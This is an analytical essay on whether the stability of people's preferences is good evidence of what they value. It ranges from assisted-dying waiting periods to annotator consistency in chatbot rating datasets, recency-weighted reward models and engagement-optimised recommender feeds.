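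Patients are also limited in what they can endorse in advance. Someone in good health may sincerely refuse to live on a ventilator, then fall ill and find the prospect more bearable than they imagined. They could have refused consistently for twenty years, considering it carefully each time, and still have been mistaken about what that life is like.

### Requests for assisted dying

Some assisted dying laws treat a repeated request as a sign of a settled will. When Oregon's law took effect in 1997, it required patients to ask a doctor aloud twice, at least 15 days apart, and once in writing. It also required two doctors to confirm that the patient was terminally ill, capable of deciding, and acting voluntarily, and it required that the patient be told about alternatives such as hospice care.

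There is good reason to check whether a wish for assisted death lasts. In a study of terminally ill Americans published in 2000, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues found that about half of those who had seriously considered euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves had changed their minds when interviewed again months later. Almost as many others had started to consider it. Considering assisted death is a much smaller step than formally requesting it, so these figures don't show how many requests would lapse.

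A two-week wait can filter out a wish that comes from a bad night or a frightening conversation. It is less useful against depression, which can last for months and produce the same request each time. Robert Briggs and colleagues reported in 2021 that nearly three quarters of people over 50 in Ireland who had said they wished to die no longer said so two years later. The wish was often linked to depression or loneliness. Most of these people were not terminally ill, but their answers show how long a wish can last before it passes. Doctors therefore have to ask why a patient is making a request, as well as whether the patient still makes it.

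Waiting also harms some people whose decision is settled. They may spend the time in pain, lose the ability to decide, or die. For this reason, lawmakers have shortened several waiting periods for assisted dying. Oregon has allowed exceptions since 2020 for patients likely to die during the wait, and California cut its period from 15 days to 48 hours in 2022. In 2021 Canada abolished its ten-day wait for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, but required at least 90 days of assessment for everyone else, because these other patients would lose more years of life to a mistake and are less likely to die while waiting.

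A repeated request that passes every check can still be easy to misread. About a third of the people who have received a prescription under Oregon's law have not died from taking the drugs. Some died of their illness first, and some may have changed their minds. Others may have wanted the drugs mainly for the reassurance that they could end their suffering if it became unbearable. Their wish to have that choice could be stable and fully endorsed even if they had no settled wish to use it.

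## Whether using stability improves what a system learns

Doctors can ask patients why they keep making a request. A company that trains a chatbot on thousands of ratings, or a video feed on millions of clicks, usually has to follow a rule instead, such as discarding ratings from people who contradict themselves. Discarding those ratings improves what the system learns only if they are worse evidence of what people value than the ratings the company keeps.

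Ghafouri and colleagues make the fullest case for using consistency in training chatbots. They sort annotators' ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each:

| Type of response | How it arises | Typical sign | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view | The score changes when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out | The score changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
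| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the answer or the task | A high score for an obvious failure, or a choice that depends on the order | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, perhaps a weak one | The score passes the checks | Train on it, and preserve disagreement between people |

### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for conflicts in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful prompts are. They counted a conflict when one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

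Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical answers. In the other 71, the person scored two different answers to nearly the same prompt and may have had a good reason to prefer one.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, they expected people to worry more about a request for pupils' personal details than about one about how a school records grades. Their percentages imply that in about 106 of the 240 conflicts, people's scores differed in the direction the researchers considered correct. The three pairs they judged equivalent are a better guide. People's scores for these differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

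Even these pairs may not be fully equivalent. Two prompts were requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One mentioned ignoring alarms, and the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated them 100 and 0, which is hard to defend. But the average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65, so many people may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

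Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given conflicting scores to the same answer from the same model. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% measurement artifacts, and one case a genuine but unsettled preference. The 57% doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers chose only inconsistent cases. One person could also contribute several cases. For example, someone who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 produced three conflicting pairs.

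The researchers classified all 18 conflicts over greetings and other generic content as non-attitudes, partly because they used the type of content to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They are probably right that few people care how a chatbot says hello. But an annotator may also score a greeting against whatever they have just read, and then the score reflects a comparison that the dataset doesn't record.

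### Whose ratings remain

Removing inconsistent annotators can change what a system learns about harm. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Here, though, "consistent" doesn't mean that people gave the same answer twice. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

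inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected among the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a person who notices the differences will have a higher score than one who rates them all alike.

The scale's upper limit may also make strict people look consistent. Suppose two people rate ten prompts, five about self-harm and five harmless ones that both rate 0. The lenient person gives the self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The strict person thinks each is 40 points worse but can't go above 100, so gives them 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100. The lenient person's inconsistency is 0.69 and the strict person's is 0.14, although they differ only in how strict they are. In the real data, the average rating for a prompt about winning the trust of children under 12 was 86, so many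 people had little room to rate it higher. Researchers could test how much this matters by repeating the comparison with prompts from the middle of the scale, or by having people rate the same prompts again.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. They also simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some verdicts would probably change whichever half was removed, because opinion on some prompts is almost evenly split, so a useful baseline would be the number that change when a random half is removed.

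Their summary also describes the gap of over 13 points between the two halves' average ratings as the shift caused by filtering. But if both halves rated the same prompts, removing one would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Filtering may not remove any particular demographic group, since age, gender, income and politics predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency. But it would remove many people with lenient views about harm, so a chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests. Its developer might want that, because helping with a dangerous request can be worse than refusing a harmless one. However, how cautious the chatbot should be is a value judgment, which the developer could make openly. Using a data-cleaning rule to make it hides the judgment from everyone who assumes that the rule only removes mistakes.

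Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model. This is hard to test because someone has to choose the test answers, and keeping only consistent ones gives an advantage to a model trained on consistent answers.

### Testing on strong preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* illustrates the difficulty. Its 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where only one answer in each pair used stored information about them. After the three-day retest, the researchers kept only pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had a preference. A reward model designed for this task predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge the answers directly.

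The retest is weak support for dropping the slight preferences. People repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few comparisons the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37, even before accounting for the answers coming from only ten people. The softmax rule predicts that people will repeat stronger preferences more often, so the difference is plausible, but the data don't measure it well.

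Keeping only strong preferences also makes prediction easier. If each answer is independent of the last, a repeat rate of 73.9% implies that even a model with perfect knowledge of people's preferences could predict at most about 85% of their strong preferences. For slight preferences, with a repeat rate of 58.6%, the limit is about 71%. A model's accuracy could rise by 14 points when its developers switch from slight to strong preferences, even if the model has learned nothing. Comparing models on the same 291 pairs avoids this problem but shows little about how they would do on close choices.

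On these figures, a slight preference carries about a third as much information as a strong one about which answer the person usually prefers, so the 382 slight preferences the researchers discarded would carry about as much as 128 strong ones. Giving slight preferences a third of the weight would keep this information while still treating them as less reliable. The 148 ties in the study could also help, because an assistant needs to know when its memory makes no difference to the user.

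A fairer test of the filter would train one model on strong preferences and another on all of them, then compare both on the same new choices, including close ones. People could also reconsider their answers before the test, so that the models would have to predict what people endorsed and not just their first reaction.

### Favouring recent answers

A changed answer may mean that someone's old preference is out of date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving recent answers more weight. They start from the Bradley–Terry model but let the value of each answer change over time. In training, a comparison made n steps before the most recent one gets weight

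γⁿ

where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from 14 steps earlier counts about half as much as the latest one.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on datasets with simulated changes in preference. In one, a reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain date and another labelled the rest. In another dataset, opinions on global issues shifted gradually from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Recency weighting improved accuracy by up to 20% when most comparisons had reversed and the change was recent, and by nearly 10% when opinions drifted between countries. The standard method did worst after a late change because it learned the old preferences, which made up most of the data. When nothing had changed, the two methods did equally well.

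Real people also contradict themselves when their preferences haven't changed, and the experiments with reward models hardly tested this. A reward model gives the same answer to the same question every time, so almost every conflict in those datasets came from the simulated change. If people's preferences are fixed but their answers are noisy, weighting by recency wastes data. With γ at 0.95, 100 steps of answers give an estimate about as precise as 39 equally weighted steps would.

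Recency and stability rules can lead to opposite actions. Suppose a user has asked for detailed answers on 80 days and then for short ones on the last 20. An assistant that follows the preference with the longest record will keep giving detailed answers, and one that discards conflicting requests will learn nothing about length. A recency rule with γ at 0.95 per day gives the last 20 days 65% of the weight, so the assistant switches to short answers. This is right if the user has learned the subject and no longer needs the detail. But the last 14 days outweigh the previous 86, so two weeks of illness or a busy spell at work could also cause the switch.

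The best value of γ depends on how fast preferences change. For a simple class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on the error when

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is the most that preferences could have changed in total, d is the number of features in the model, and T is the number of time steps. With 8 features, 100 steps and B at 2, γ is 0.95. The formula requires a company to know B, and retests could help it find out. The faster people's disagreement with their earlier answers grows over time, the lower γ should be. Used this way, stability tells the learner how quickly evidence goes out of date and doesn't decide which answers to believe.

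Recency weighting also assumes that people's present preferences should take priority. Son and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model trained this way stops learning once they release it, so future users get a model fitted to past preferences.

### Longer visits and less value

Recommender systems mostly learn from behaviour, such as what people click on and how long they watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a well-meaning company that relies on this evidence could make its users worse off. In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether the user visits at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences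 as what the user really wants.

Suppose each item is worth v on average while the user still has an interest in the content, and spending the same time elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the interest continues with probability q. Any item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness. The average value and length of a visit are then

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

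length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those the user keeps watching on impulse after losing interest. Each item in the second group leaves the user worse off by W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. The user wants two items on average and gains 2 from each. As the company makes its content more moreish, this happens:

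| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user quits | 0 |

A company that took longer visits as a sign of satisfaction would see steady progress until p reached 0.8. If it then moved p one step further, the user would leave.

Longer visits can also mean that the user is better off. If the company keeps p at 0 and makes its content interesting for longer, so that q rises to 0.75, the user watches four items and gains 8. With q at 0.5 and p at two thirds, the user would also watch four items but gain only 2, so average visit length can't distinguish the two cases. Checking whether the behaviour is stable doesn't help either, because the probabilities in this model are the same on every visit, which makes a user who regularly scrolls for too long as predictable as one who enjoys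 the whole visit.

Making content more moreish isn't always harmful, because the feature that appeals to impulse may also make an item more enjoyable. In that case, value can rise with p before it falls. So a company can't solve the problem simply by making its content as dull as possible.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies use surveys to learn which kind of content they have. A company could ask people after each visit whether the time was well spent. In the example with p at 0.8, visits that end after one item are worth 2 on average, while those that last for ten are worth about −2.3. With p at 0, every extra item adds 2. If satisfaction falls as visits get longer, the company should rely less on viewing time. It could also ask how long people had meant to stay. If they wanted two items and watched six, the four extra items imply a p of 0.8. But reducing regretted time can't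 be the only goal, since a company could achieve that by having no visitors.

A company could use a small number of survey answers to decide which kinds of content it can trust its much larger record of behaviour for. Kleinberg and colleagues don't propose replacing behavioural data with surveys, because surveys produce far less data than clicks.

### What return visits show

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at whether people come back. They assume that a useful visit makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of a merely moreish one fades quickly. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at time t is

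λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂exp(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the user's basic rate of visiting, the sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. α₁ and α₂ are the average numbers of further visits that one visit directly sets off through impulse and through value, and both depend on what the user saw. β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly each effect fades, and β₁ must be larger than β₂.

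For example, suppose one visit leads to 0.4 further visits through impulse and 0.2 through value, and that these effects decay at rates of β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.1 per day. Impulse produces twice as many extra visits in total, but its share falls from 98% immediately after the first visit to 12% three days later. The timing lets a learner separate the two effects, work out which content produces each, and recommend the content that brings people back after several days.

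Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under mild conditions, given enough data from their model. In experiments with artificial data, recommendations based on estimated value gave simulated users much more value than recommendations based on engagement did. But the simulated users followed the same assumptions as the learner, so the experiments show that the method can recover the two parts, not that the slower part is value in real people.

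The obvious difficulty is that habit can also bring people back reliably, as it does with smokers. Agarwal and colleagues include impulse in their model for the same reason, but they leave out long-term addiction. In the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people's use was still lower several weeks after payments for cutting back had ended, so habits can last much longer than a passing impulse. The model would probably count such a habit as value, because it separates impulse from value only by how quickly their effects fade.

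Return visits can also understate value. Someone who finds a flat on a housing website may not come back for years because they no longer need it. A short video that explains how to fix a tap may bring fewer returns than a series that never fully explains it. A company rewarded for returns would have reason to favour the series, or to send more notifications.

Returning to an app after a long break would be better evidence that people value it, because their habits should be weaker by then. Researchers could pay randomly chosen users to stay away from an app for two months and then ask whether they want it back. Some might still return because their friends use it, even if they and their friends all wished the app didn't exist.

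### What it costs to correct a feed

Users can teach a feed to stop showing tempting videos by skipping them, rather than waiting for the company to infer what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates when this is worth the effort. In its model, system 2 decides whether to open an item, system 1 determines how long the user then spends on it, and the feed chooses items to maximise time spent.

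Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to someone at work and a favourite singer's music is worth 8, because it is enjoyable but distracting. The singer's music holds people's attention for longer, so the feed prefers to play it. To change this, the user has to turn it down and lose the 8 it would have brought. If most other users give the feed reason to keep recommending the singer, this is worthwhile only when the user looks ahead by more than

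r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

interactions, where r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. Here that is 10/2, or 5. If the singer's music were worth 9, it would be 10. The closer the two options are in value, the longer the user has to look ahead, although there is also less to gain.

A user who doesn't look far enough ahead will accept the tempting item every time. In the learner's data, this looks like a perfectly stable preference for that item, but part of the stability comes from how hard it is for the user to signal any other preference to the feed.

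An extra button can reduce the foresight a user needs. Suppose that the singer's music holds attention for twice as long as the calm music, and that the user can express disinterest with a click that takes 1 unit of effort. The required foresight falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The user's best strategy is to click every time the singer appears but still listen a little less than half the time. A filter that discarded inconsistent choices would throw out this attempt to correct the feed. A better system would keep the mixed choices and learn what the clicks mean.

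Shirali assumes that users know how much they will enjoy each item and that the feed models their strategies correctly. Real users may not know whether skipping a video changes anything, so the burden on them could be greater. This is a reason for companies to explain what their buttons do and let people say directly what they want to see less of.

### Weighting, filtering, modelling and asking again

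These methods correct different problems:

| Method | Most useful when | Can go wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Some people answer at random | Those removed share a point of view |
| Weighting by reliability | Reliability varies and there are enough repeats to measure it | The most reliable people share a bias |
| Weighting by recency | Preferences have really changed | The latest answers reflect a passing state |
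| Modelling impulse | People choose differently in the moment and in advance | The model mistakes habit for value |
| Asking again | The new question avoids what distorted the first answer | The same influence affects both answers |

Weighting is usually safer than filtering because it retains some information from every annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each annotator's contribution to the training error by a reliability score. In PluriHarms this would still favour strict annotators, but less than filtering would. A developer could limit the effect by comparing reliability among annotators with similar average ratings, so that none lost influence merely for being lenient.

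Measuring reliability with a few repeats needn't be expensive. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a cost of $5,000 and gives 100 repeats per person. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats, which is enough to detect most people who answer at random but not to rank everyone else. With 20 repeats, someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 65% to 95%.

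Asking every question twice is often a poor use of money. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 answers to two-option questions, and each answer matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time. If it asks 500 questions twice and keeps the matching pairs, it will have about 340 labels that are 94% accurate. If it asks 1,000 questions once, it will have 1,000 labels that are 80% accurate, which together contain about a fifth more information. A model that allows for error could therefore learn more from the larger set. Asking again is more valuable when the question changes, as when a company asks someone after a long visit whether it was worthwhile.

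Modelling is the only one of these methods that treats a conflict as evidence about how the person makes decisions. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* gives the example of a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. Overruling system 1 takes effort, which lowers the value of the choice by ψ for each unit of reward system 1 gives up. The dieter picks the smoothie now only if ψ is at most 2. System 1 discounts the next day's rewards more than system 2 does (the discount factors are 0.6 and 0.99), so the dieter picks the smoothie for the next day if ψ is at most 3.3.

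A dieter with ψ at 3 eats the doughnut whenever it is available and orders the smoothie whenever the choice is for tomorrow. Filtering would either keep both patterns because each is stable or discard both because they conflict. A learner that assumes a single rational decision-maker can misread the person's goals and suggest changes that make them worse off, as happened in the simulations. A learner with the two-system model can explain both patterns and help the dieter order in advance. But it needs to observe both kinds of choice, and it counts the smoothie as the true goal only because the researchers decided that only system 2's rewards matter.

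The most convincing test would compare results for users. A company could build two assistants from the same data, one with stability weighting and one without, and let people use each for a month in random order. It could then ask which one they wanted to keep. It could ask again after they had gone a month without either, when any habit had weakened. Predicting more of people's repeated answers wouldn't be enough, since an assistant could do that by learning their habits.
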